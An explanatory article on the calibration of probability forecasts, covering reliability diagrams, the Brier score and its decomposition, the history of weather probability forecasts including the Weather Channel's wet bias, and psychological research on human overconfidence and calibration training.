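# Calibration of probability forecasts: its history, its value to users and its limits as a reason for trust

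## What does it mean for probability forecasts to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which they state a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which they state 20%, and so on for every probability they use. The definition is the same whether the forecaster is a person, a committee, a statistical model or a neural network, because it concerns only the stated probabilities and the outcomes. Meteorologists often call calibration "reliability". *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an early review of the research, lists other names that have since fallen out of use, including "realism", "external validity" and "secondary validity".

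In symbols, a forecaster is calibrated if

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{forecast} = p) = p$$

for every value p that they use. The bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is the probability of the event on those occasions when the forecast is p. Nothing else about the occasion enters. As ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* points out, this makes calibration a statement about an average over all the circumstances that lead to the same forecast, and not about any one of them. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give a small example. Cases come in two equally common kinds, and the event has a probability of 0.9 in one kind and 0.1 in the other. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens in half of all cases, even though 0.5 is the wrong number for each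 kind.

### Checking a degree of belief

On the subjectivist view, which Bruno de Finetti set out in 1937, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and the world contains no "correct" value to check it against. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) open *Calibration of probabilities* with this view, then remark that one can still look at the rain gauge. However, the gauge shows only whether it rained, not a probability such as 0.7.

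A single outcome provides very little evidence about whether a probability forecast was right, and it can refute only a forecast of 0 or 1. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 also gives dry weather a probability of 0.3, so a dry day doesn't prove them wrong.

Many forecasts together can provide strong evidence of miscalibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues imagine a judge who assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 turn out to be true. If 0.7 had been right for each, about 7,000 would have been true, with a standard deviation of about 46. Bad luck cannot explain a shortfall of almost 7,000. This reasoning requires the propositions to be independent. If all 10,000 depended on the same storm, they would be true or false together and would provide little more evidence than one. There is no sharp line between too few forecasts and enough. Out of ten independent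 events that each have a probability of 0.7, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time, so a record of five out of ten is weak evidence against a forecaster who assigned 0.7 to each.

The long record contradicts the judge's practice of assigning 0.7 to propositions of that sort. A subjectivist can accept this without granting that any single proposition had a true probability. But they must accept grouping together propositions that may have nothing in common except the number the judge gave them.

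Subjectivists have their own test, coherence, which requires a person's probabilities to obey the rules of probability. The probabilities of rain and of no rain must add up to 1, and rain with thunder cannot be more probable than rain. We can check coherence without observing the weather, but it does not guarantee calibration. A forecaster in a desert who gives rain a probability of 0.9 and dry weather 0.1 every day of the year is coherent but badly calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues also note that an assessor can follow the axioms consistently and still be badly calibrated.

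Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that whether a coherent person should expect to be calibrated depends on feedback. An assessor who learns every earlier outcome before making the next assessment should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, an assessor who regards a set of events as interchangeable should expect calibration only if they also regard the events as independent. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the assessor thinks the two equally likely. Before seeing any tosses, they can only say 0.5 for each one. Yet they know that the share of heads in a long run will be near 0.9 or 0.1, so they know in advance that their forecasts will look badly calibrated. If they can watch the tosses, their forecasts soon move close to the actual share of heads. Poor calibration therefore doesn't prove that an assessor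 is incoherent, though the 0.5 would still have misled anyone who took it for a frequency.

### The calibration curve

The usual way to examine a forecaster's record is to draw a calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram. The basic method is still the one in the 1976 review. Researchers collect many probabilities for questions whose answers they know or soon will know, then sort the probabilities into groups, such as 0.60 to 0.69. For each group, they plot the share of events that happened against the average stated probability. With perfect calibration and plenty of data, the points lie on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal.

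If the forecaster uses only a few round values, the forecasts can be grouped by value. A statistical model may never produce the same probability twice, so someone has to choose the groups. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) show in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that the curve for one set of rain forecasts looks drastically different with nine, ten or eleven groups.

Overconfidence looks different on the curve depending on the question. In many experiments, people choose an answer and then say how sure they are that it is right. Overconfident people are right less often than they say, so their points lie below the diagonal. Rain forecasts run over the whole scale from 0 to 1, so a forecaster can be too sure of rain or too sure of dry weather. A forecaster who is too sure of dry weather states too low a probability of rain, which puts the point above the diagonal. An overconfident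 rain forecaster therefore has a curve flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe this pattern in 4,138 precipitation forecasts that H. E. Root reported in 1962. An underconfident forecaster, whose probabilities stay too close to the middle of the scale, has a curve steeper than the diagonal.

Usage of "overconfident" and "underconfident" varies. ICLR Blogposts label every point below the diagonal overconfident and every point above it underconfident, and by that rule the left half of Root's curve would count as underconfidence. It is more natural to call forecasts overconfident when they are closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies are. A curve that lies entirely below the diagonal then shows bias, because the forecaster overstates the chance of rain at every level.

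A small invented record shows the pattern in numbers. Over 100 days a forecaster uses just two probabilities of rain, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Stated probability of rain | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 28 | 0.7 |
| All days | 100 | 46 | 0.46 |

Rain fell on 30% of the days when the forecaster said 20%, and on 70% of the days when they said 80%. Both forecasts are too extreme by 10 percentage points, so the forecaster is overconfident. Comparing only the average forecast with the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, would miss this, because the two are close over the 100 days, at 44% and 46%. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call a match between those two averages "global balance". It is a much weaker property than calibration because errors in opposite directions cancel.

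The record covers only a hundred days, and both gaps are slightly under two standard deviations, so part of the pattern could be chance. The arithmetic that follows assumes that the observed frequencies match the true probabilities.

### The Brier score

People who compare forecasters usually want a number rather than a curve. The oldest score still in wide use comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score ranges from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added together the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so its scores are twice as large as modern ones.

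On the 60 days with a forecast of 0.2, the squared error is 0.64 for each of the 18 rainy days and 0.04 for each of the 42 dry days. On the 40 days with a forecast of 0.8, it is 0.04 for each of the 28 rainy days and 0.64 for each of the 12 dry days. The squared errors add up to 22, so the Brier score, which is their average over the 100 days, is 0.22.

Why square the difference? Brier's worry was that forecasters would play the system, stating whatever would earn a good score instead of what they thought. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but states p. The Brier score they should expect is

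$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and the only way to make this as small as possible is to state p = q. With a belief of 0.7, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 0.9 has 0.25 and a forecast of 1 has 0.30. Without the squaring this fails. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain of rain.

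A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) says that Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy seem to have coined the term in 1968, though the idea goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Counting how often a forecast falls on the wrong side of one half is proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

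### Murphy's split

A Brier score of 0.22 does not reveal what is wrong with the forecasts, or whether anything is. In 1973 Murphy, a meteorologist, showed how to divide the score into parts:

**Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution**

Sort the N forecasts by the value stated. Write P<sub>k</sub> for the k-th value, n<sub>k</sub> for the number of times the forecaster used it, f<sub>k</sub> for the observed frequency of the event on those occasions, and b for the base rate. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives formulas that in this notation become

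$$\text{Brier score} = b(1-b) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2 - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - b)^2$$

*Uncertainty*, b(1 − b), depends only on the weather. In the example it is 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.2484, close to its maximum of 0.25, which occurs when it rains on half of all days. Where it rains on one day in twenty, it is 0.0475. Forecasters in dry places therefore get low Brier scores easily, and it makes no sense to use raw scores to rank them against forecasters in wet places.

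*Miscalibration* is the average squared gap between each forecast probability and how often the event happened when that probability was given. Both gaps here are 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0100. Murphy called this part "reliability", which is confusing because it grows as forecasts become less reliable. Machine-learning researchers more often average the absolute gaps to get the expected calibration error, which is 0.1 here.

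*Resolution* is a matter of how far the groups differ from the base rate in what happened, whatever the forecaster said about them. Here it is 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.46)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.46)² = 0.0384. It enters with a minus sign because telling wetter days from drier ones lowers the score. Altogether,

0.2484 + 0.0100 − 0.0384 = 0.22

which agrees with the direct count.

Siegert found a simpler way to see where the parts of the Brier score come from. Replacing each forecast of 0.2 with 0.3 and each forecast of 0.8 with 0.7, the frequencies that occurred, lowers the score from 0.22 to 0.21. The difference of 0.01 is the miscalibration. Replacing every forecast with the base rate of 0.46 gives a score of 0.2484, which is the uncertainty, and the difference between that and 0.21 is the resolution. The same subtraction works for other scores. Both replacements use hindsight, since the frequencies and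 the base rate could be calculated only after all hundred outcomes were known.

The decomposition also gives a minimum standard. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should score below its uncertainty term, meaning that its resolution should exceed its miscalibration. The rain forecaster passes, with a score of 0.22 against an uncertainty term of 0.2484. The test is not demanding, and Siegert notes that the base rate is often a poor benchmark. Where the seasons differ, a forecaster can beat it just by knowing the time of year. The decomposition is exact when the forecaster uses a limited set of values, but it generally leaves a remainder when someone has to sort continuous forecasts into ranges first.

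The split shows why calibration is only one part of forecast quality. Suppose a second forecaster, over the same 100 days, says 0.40 on 50 days, of which 20 are rainy, and 0.52 on the other 50, of which 26 are rainy. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the rates of rain in the two groups are so close that resolution is only 0.0036, and the Brier score is 0.2448, worse than the overconfident forecaster's 0.22. A better Brier score is not evidence of better calibration, because the score assesses calibration and resolution together, as Prati and Johari (2026) write in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*.

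Brier warned in 1950 that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, because it also matters how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery state the aim as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible, subject to calibration. The calibration condition is needed because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can achieve it by always forecasting 0 or 1.

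Calibration and resolution together do not cover everything people want from a forecast. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster thinks, quality is the match between forecasts and observations, and value is the benefit to people who use forecasts to make decisions. Calibration and resolution are aspects of quality. Proper scoring rules are a way to encourage consistency. Value depends on who is using the forecast and what they stand to gain or lose, so the hundred days in the table are not enough to determine it.

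## How did weather forecasters come to check their probabilities?

Weather forecasts included numerical odds before there were national weather services. *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) traces probabilities and odds back more than 200 years, although meteorologists had long believed that the idea began in 1906. The habit of checking forecasts developed later. In an article on the tornado forecasts that Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published in 1884, Murphy remarks that verification (comparing forecasts with what happened) had received little attention before 1880.

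In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed attaching a number from 1 to 5 to every prediction to show how far the forecaster trusted it. One bulletin could carry several grades, such as a 5 for fine weather across a district and a 2 for showers on its coast. Gill (2008), in *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers*, reprints Cooke's explanation of the grades, which gives expected error rates for two of them. Lichtenstein and colleagues report how often predictions in the top three grades came true, from a set of 1,951 predictions.

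| Cooke's grade | What the grade was supposed to mean | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost absolute certainty | 98.5% |
| 4 | Wrong about once in ten times | 93.8% |
| 3 | Wrong about four times in ten | 78.7% |

The grades sorted the predictions well, since predictions with higher grades succeeded more often. But anyone who took the explanations of the grades literally would have trusted the doubtful predictions too little. A grade of 3 implied a success rate of about 60%, but the actual rate was almost 79%, so in modern terms Cooke was underconfident at that grade.

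### Brier and the Weather Bureau

Others took up the idea from time to time. Brier cites a 1920 article by Cleve Hallenbeck on forecasting precipitation in percentages and a 1949 article by Saul Price on thunderstorms. In a 1944 Weather Bureau paper, which Lyons quotes in a blog post, Brier had argued that probabilities would make forecasts more valuable and easier to verify. He also held that the forecaster's duty ends with "accurate and unbiased estimates of the probabilities", and that users should decide what to do about the weather.

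By 1950 meteorologists had been arguing about verification for more than half a century. Members of the Bureau's Short Range Forecast Development Section tried Brier's new score for several months on experimental six-hour precipitation forecasts. The score drew some criticism at first. Brier attributed most of it to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment among people who had discovered that they could rarely forecast rain with much confidence.

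Brier also compared stated probabilities with observed frequencies in a series of 85 rain forecasts. The two seemed to be related, but Brier concluded that the forecaster ought to adjust the scale. According to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988), Brier's score was by then among the most widely used for rain probabilities, and the National Weather Service, the Bureau's successor, was using a slightly modified version that Sanders had published in 1963.

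### Larger records

In 1951 Williams asked eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City to attach one of six probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, to each 12-hour precipitation forecast. Over 1,095 forecasts, they overstated the chance of precipitation through most of the range. Sanders's 1958 collection of 12,635 forecasts was better calibrated, and covered wind, gusts, temperature, cloud, visibility and thunderstorms as well as precipitation. Root's 1962 precipitation forecasts had the overconfident pattern described earlier. This work was not well known outside meteorology. Lichtenstein and colleagues, who were psychologists, learned of Cooke, Williams and Sanders from an unpublished 1969 manuscript by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa.

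Forecasters in the United States began routinely issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1973) wrote in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* that meteorology was apparently the only field that regularly published probability forecasts. The programme produced more records than any laboratory could. *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, a later review, describes the field as unique for its very large sets of closely evaluated forecasts.

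The Weather Bureau's figures run from April 1967 to March 1968 and come from offices all over the country. Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted a quarter of them, more than 16,800 forecasts for each curve. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was only 0.03 for the period immediately after the forecast and 0.05 for the third period ahead. The curve for the third period looks worse than its average because it is furthest from the diagonal at high probabilities, which forecasters seldom used so far ahead.

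Results like these depend on what counts as rain. Winkler and Murphy studied a year of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, 3,174 for six-hour periods and 2,936 for twelve-hour periods. It was unclear whether the forecasters had meant to include a "trace" of precipitation, which is less than a hundredth of an inch, so Winkler and Murphy analyzed the forecasts both ways. The six-hour probabilities were too high if traces did not count, and the twelve-hour ones were too low if they did. Calibration was very good in the other two cases.

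The public can also misunderstand what event a probability refers to. Gill describes a 2005 study by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues in which most New Yorkers, who had long experience of rain probabilities, correctly took a 30% chance of rain to mean three chances in ten. In four European cities where forecasts did not use probabilities, most people thought it meant rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area.

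Temperature was a harder test, because forecasters did not normally give probabilities for it. Between August 1972 and March 1973, Murphy and Winkler had two experienced forecasters in Denver state ranges that they thought had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the day's high or the night's low. Over 132 forecasts, the narrower ranges contained the actual temperature 45% of the time and the wider ones 73%, differences from the stated chances small enough to be due to chance. Two other forecasters used ranges with fixed widths of 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit and stated the probability that the temperature would fall inside. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that these forecasters' probabilities were too high across the whole range of probabilities they used. With only two people using each method, the difference in results could be due to the people as easily as to the method.

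### Why were the forecasters so well calibrated?

In 1976 Murphy gave Lichtenstein and colleagues two reasons why the Weather Bureau's figures were better than most others. Its forecasters had gained experience with probabilities over the years, and its figures came from real work, whereas some earlier figures came from experiments or concerned events that forecasters did not usually give probabilities for.

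Practice cannot be the whole explanation. In the early 1970s Murphy and Winkler collected 7,188 rain probabilities from forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle, some made before the forecasters saw a computer system's predictions and some made after. Their service had issued rain probabilities for years, yet these forecasters overstated the chance of rain much as Williams's had in 1951. This result fits the second reason better than the first, although the two offices may not be typical of the country.

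A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain for tomorrow also has the advantage of knowing the outcome by tomorrow night, and Kadane and Lichtenstein's result about feedback suggests why this should matter. Forecasters face the same question, about the same place, hundreds of times a year, so if it rains on half of the days given 30%, the error soon becomes hard to miss. Someone who assesses a different sort of question each time has no comparable record to learn from. The weather data alone can't show how much each advantage contributes, since forecasters have all of them at once. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that daily experience explained the forecasters' success, but they wanted research on how much training people need and what kind of feedback works best.

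### The wet bias

The wish to avoid blame may have given Williams's forecasters a motive to overstate the chance of rain. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that people are much less likely to complain about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one.

The Brier score penalises forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. Someone who believes that the chance is 10% but announces 30% raises their expected score from 0.09 to 0.13, though this penalty may not outweigh the prospect of angry telephone calls after unexpected rain. Overstating the chance of rain is also a poor way to protect the public, because users have different things to lose. Gill gives the example of a farmer who needs a little rain after spreading fertiliser, and so waits to spread it until the chance of rain reaches 80%. If the forecaster believes the chance is 65% but announces 80% to protect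 people without umbrellas, the farmer may waste the fertiliser.

The best-documented wet bias is in the forecasts of The Weather Channel, a commercial American broadcaster. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) collected about 169,000 forecasts from its website for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. The average probability of precipitation in the same-day forecasts was 23%, but precipitation fell 18% of the time. In the warm half of the year, the figures were 26% and just under 18%.

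Most of the miscalibration was at low probabilities. The Weather Channel gave a same-day precipitation probability of 20% on 4,930 occasions, and precipitation followed on only 5.5% of them. Probabilities from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

Bickel and Kim suggest that this bias came from the software the Weather Channel's meteorologists used. The meteorologists did not type in probabilities. They changed the description of the weather, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software looked for the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated all values in that range as more or less equivalent. This would explain why the bias was concentrated there, and why the same-day and next-day figures contained so few 10% forecasts. The forecasters may also have hedged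 for fear of blame, since a storm is most embarrassing when the forecast gave it almost no chance. Their changes were still worthwhile, because forecasts for the first six days, which they edited, were considerably more skilful than the later ones, which they mostly left alone.

A larger study casts doubt on whether the wet bias is general. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million probability of precipitation (PoP) forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. They compared The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service (NWS) and with CustomWeather, a San Francisco company. The averages for next-day forecasts were as follows.

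| Provider | Cool season: average forecast | Cool season: observed frequency | Warm season: average forecast | Warm season: observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | 20.1% | 21.8% | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| The Weather Channel | 24.8% | 21.6% | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| CustomWeather | 27.6% | 30.7% | 26.0% | 32.4% |

CustomWeather's observed frequencies are higher because its forecasts covered 24 hours and the others covered 12. Only The Weather Channel overstated the chance of precipitation, and its warm-season bias, the larger one in the earlier study, had almost disappeared. The study left out same-day forecasts, so it could not show whether their bias had disappeared too. The National Weather Service's forecasts understated the chance of precipitation on average, but part of that may come from how it displayed them. It did not show probabilities of 0% and rarely showed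 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%, as they thought most users would.

The study also tested each stated probability separately, and most of the National Weather Service's values failed a strict statistical test of calibration in the warm season. Rounding accounted for some of this, since a forecast of 40% seemed to stand for anything between 40% and 50%. Adding five percentage points to the middle values of the next-day forecasts would have brought them closer to the observed frequencies. The Weather Channel had some larger errors. When it gave a 70% chance for the next day, precipitation followed 84% of the time, more often than when it gave 80%.

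These errors had little effect on the National Weather Service's scores. Its next-day forecasts had a Brier score 47% below the uncertainty term in the cool season and 36% below it in the warm season. Resolution lowered the score far more than miscalibration raised it. For forecasts three days ahead, the margins fell to 33% and 22%, mostly because resolution fell. Calibration need not worsen at longer lead times, since a forecaster who knows less can stay calibrated by keeping probabilities closer to the base rate.

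### Correcting the computer

The Weather Channel's long-range forecasts often strayed far from the base rate. Its meteorologists rarely adjusted forecasts more than six days ahead, so these were mostly unedited computer guidance. In 2004–06 its most common probabilities for eight and nine days ahead were 0% and 60%. The observed frequency after different nine-day forecasts ranged only from 12% to 32%, and Bickel and Kim concluded that calibrated forecasts would have stayed within that range. At both lead times, a user would have done better with the base rate.

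The company deliberately issued very few forecasts of 50% that far ahead. Bickel and colleagues explain that the company believed users would take 50% as an admission of ignorance. In fact, a 50% forecast would have meant that precipitation was much more likely than usual, because it fell on only about a fifth of occasions.

Meteorologists can also get probabilities from an ensemble, a set of computer forecasts for the same time that differ in their starting conditions or in the model used. If 15 out of 50 forecasts predict rain, the simplest estimate of the probability of rain is 30%. This estimate is reliable only if the forecasts differ from one another about as much as the weather tends to differ from them. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) note in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* that ensembles tend to be "underdispersive". This means that their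 forecasts are too much alike, which makes the raw probabilities overconfident.

Their remedy first corrects each forecast in the ensemble for its usual bias. It then replaces each forecast's single value, say a temperature of 20 degrees, with a curve that spreads the probability over nearby values. The final forecast is a weighted average of these curves. Even when every computer forecast gives 20 degrees, the result leaves some probability for 18 or 22.

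## What did Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips find about human judgment?

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips found that most people outside weather forecasting were poorly calibrated, usually because they were too sure of themselves. They reviewed the evidence three times, in a report of August 1976, a book chapter in 1977 and a chapter covering work up to 1980. The last came out in 1982 in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a collection edited by Daniel Kahneman, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky.

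The US military paid for much of this work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency sponsored the 1976 report as part of a programme to bring new decision-making methods to the Department of Defense, and the Office of Naval Research sponsored a 1981 version of the final review. One of the programme's methods was decision analysis, which breaks a choice into possible outcomes and gives each a probability and a value. The probabilities often have to come from human judgment. Lichtenstein and colleagues chose examples to suit their sponsors, such as whether an enemy was planning an attack, and warned that even the best analysis could fail if these judgments were wrong.

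### The tasks

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from general-knowledge questions, because the experimenter can check the answers immediately. In a half-range task, people choose between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and then state the probability that they chose correctly. These probabilities run from 0.5 to 1, because a pure guess has an even chance of being right. In a full-range task, people state the probability, from 0 to 1, that a given statement is true, such as "Absinthe is a precious stone."

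For unknown quantities, such as the population of a country, experimenters usually asked people for a few values that divide up the possibilities. People might give a low value that they thought had a 1% chance of being above the truth, and a high value that they thought had a 1% chance of being below it. The truth should then fall outside that range 2% of the time.

### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

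In 1973 Hazard and Peterson gave 40 members of the armed forces at the Defense Intelligence School 50 half-range questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. The group was substantially overconfident. Lichtenstein found much the same calibration curve among 19 of her colleagues at the Oregon Research Institute, and Phillips and a colleague found it among British undergraduates who answered different questions. According to Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on a later Navy project by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's group, a typical study found average confidence of 80% when 65% of answers were correct. Even people who were completely certain might be right only 80% of the time.

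Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tried nearly impossible tasks. They asked people to judge whether European or Asian children had drawn certain sketches, and to predict from charts whether stocks would be higher or lower in three weeks. People were right 53% of the time about the sketches and 47% of the time about the stocks, and their confidence did not indicate which answers were right. In a third task, people had to tell European handwriting from American. Those who had first studied ten labelled samples got 71% right, while those who had studied unlabelled samples got 51% right. The first group was also much better calibrated.

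Overconfidence was therefore worst where people knew least. On very easy questions, people were right more often than they expected. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments or parts of experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were strongly correlated (0.91), so people could tell that some tests were harder than others, but they didn't adjust their confidence enough.

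If researchers label questions as hard because many participants got them wrong, some questions will get that label only through bad luck, and confidence will look too high on them. To avoid this, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, fixed the difficulty of 500 questions in advance. Each question compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, and counted as easy if one number was more than about 1.84 times the other. Participants got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. Of the 12 who had no training in probability assessment, 10 were underconfident on the easy questions, though 11 were overconfident on the test as a whole. Difficulty therefore still affected how well confidence matched accuracy, though probably less strongly.

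The hard-easy effect makes it risky to compare the calibration of different people. Someone who knows more about a subject will find the same test easier, and may look less overconfident for that reason alone. To hold difficulty constant, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated in their own field. In another comparison, graduate students were only slightly better calibrated than the usual volunteers, mostly undergraduates, on questions of matched difficulty. Lichtenstein and colleagues took the graduate students to be the more intelligent group because their university had selected them strictly, which is a rough measure of intelligence. Both comparisons suggest that knowing the answers is a different skill from judging how likely they are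 to be right.

Expertise did help in a 1962 study of clinical judgment by Oskamp, but not in a way that separates the two skills. He asked 28 undergraduates, 23 trainees and 21 experienced clinical psychologists to judge from 200 personality-test profiles whether each patient had entered hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were generally overconfident, but underconfident on the easy profiles. The undergraduates were the most overconfident overall, with 70% correct and average confidence of 78%.

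A few results did not fit the general picture. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked 150 Israeli students for the probabilities of 15 possible events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. The students had no special training or expertise in foreign affairs, yet their calibration curve stayed very close to the diagonal over most of its length. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain this result, though they wondered whether it reflected a special attribute of Israelis.

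### Ranges that are too narrow

People did even worse when they had to give ranges. In the best-known early study, an unpublished draft from 1969, Alpert and Raiffa tested students at Harvard Business School. One group gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time but missed it 46% of the time. Another group was asked for more extreme values, which should have reduced the misses to 0.2%, but its ranges were barely wider and missed 40% of the time.

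Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed this and later studies and concluded that between 20% and 50% of true values typically fell outside ranges meant to miss 2%. Lack of information does not seem to fully explain this. In a 1973 experiment by Brown, people estimated 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index at the end of 1970, with extensive historical figures in front of them. The true value fell outside their ranges 42% of the time. For 11 of the questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the true value.

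A common explanation is that people start from their best guess and don't move far enough away from it, which Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring and adjustment. If so, removing the best guess from the task should help. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards compared two ways of asking about the same quantities. When people had to produce the values themselves, 34% of true answers fell outside the range. When the experimenters named the values and people supplied probabilities, for instance that Canada's population was over 25 million, only 5% did. The groups had at most nine people each. Other researchers still found overconfidence when the experimenter supplied the values, so anchoring is at best a partial explanation. But the size of the error does depend on the form of the question as well as the person answering it.

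Feedback improved people's ranges, but the ranges still missed the true value too often. In three sets of experiments, people gave ranges, learned how often they had missed, and tried again, in some cases over several sessions. The table shows how often the true value fell outside ranges that were meant to miss it 2% of the time.

| Experiment | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, two groups combined | 39% | 23% |
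| Alpert and Raiffa, a third group | 21% | 9% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding | 39% | 12% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, first group | 32% | 20% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, second group | 46% | 24% |

In their feedback, Alpert and Raiffa urged people to spread out their extreme values, so some of the improvement may have come from following that instruction rather than from learning how much they knew. Such urging could also backfire. When Hession and McCarthy urged their students to check that the middle part of each range covered half of the probability, most made that part narrower, and 47% of true values fell outside the students' outer limits.

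### Can people learn to be calibrated?

The first training experiment was one of the most encouraging. In 1958 Adams and Adams had people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, with 156 pairs in each of five sessions. After each session, 14 people saw their own calibration curves and a tally of how often they had been right at each level of confidence. Thirteen had smaller calibration errors on the last day than on the first, and the average error fell by 48%. Six others received no such feedback, and their errors grew by 36%. In a later experiment, eight people who practised with feedback on coloured dots, true-or-false statements and lifted weights were then better calibrated on the word test than eight who practised without feedback.

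Oskamp's experiment narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in two ways. He trained some of his undergraduates to read the personality profiles better, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%. He taught others about calibration, and their confidence fell from 78% to 74%. Their accuracy stayed at 68%, so they were better calibrated but no better at judging patients.

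Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) ran the most intensive training programme, reported in *Training for calibration*. They gave people individual feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Calibration improved, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had seemed to use probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before the training began. The early gain suggests that people mostly learned to use lower numbers, which can be learned from one round of feedback, rather than to tell what they knew from what they didn't.

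The 500-question study supports this reading. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared the 12 untrained people with 15 who had completed their training and with eight experts, including themselves, who all knew the research on overconfidence.

| Group | Share correct | Average confidence minus share correct | Miscalibration | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.4% | +5.7 points | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
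| Trained | 66.7% | −2.9 points | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75.0% | −6.8 points | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

The last column shows the rise in average confidence from the hard to the easy questions, divided by the rise in accuracy. A perfect score is 1. The experts knew that people are usually overconfident and tried so hard to avoid it that all eight were underconfident. They were about as badly calibrated as the untrained group, but in the opposite direction. The trained group had the best calibration, but was no more sensitive to difficulty than the untrained group. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that the trained group was lucky to get a test about as hard as the ones it had trained on.

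The experts were the most sensitive to difficulty, which the paper presents as a clear advantage. The figures in the table don't support Perceptronics' later claim about the same experiment, that the experts were no more sensitive than anyone else and that their correction was purely technical. The figures also show that even people who had spent years studying the hard-easy effect could not get rid of it.

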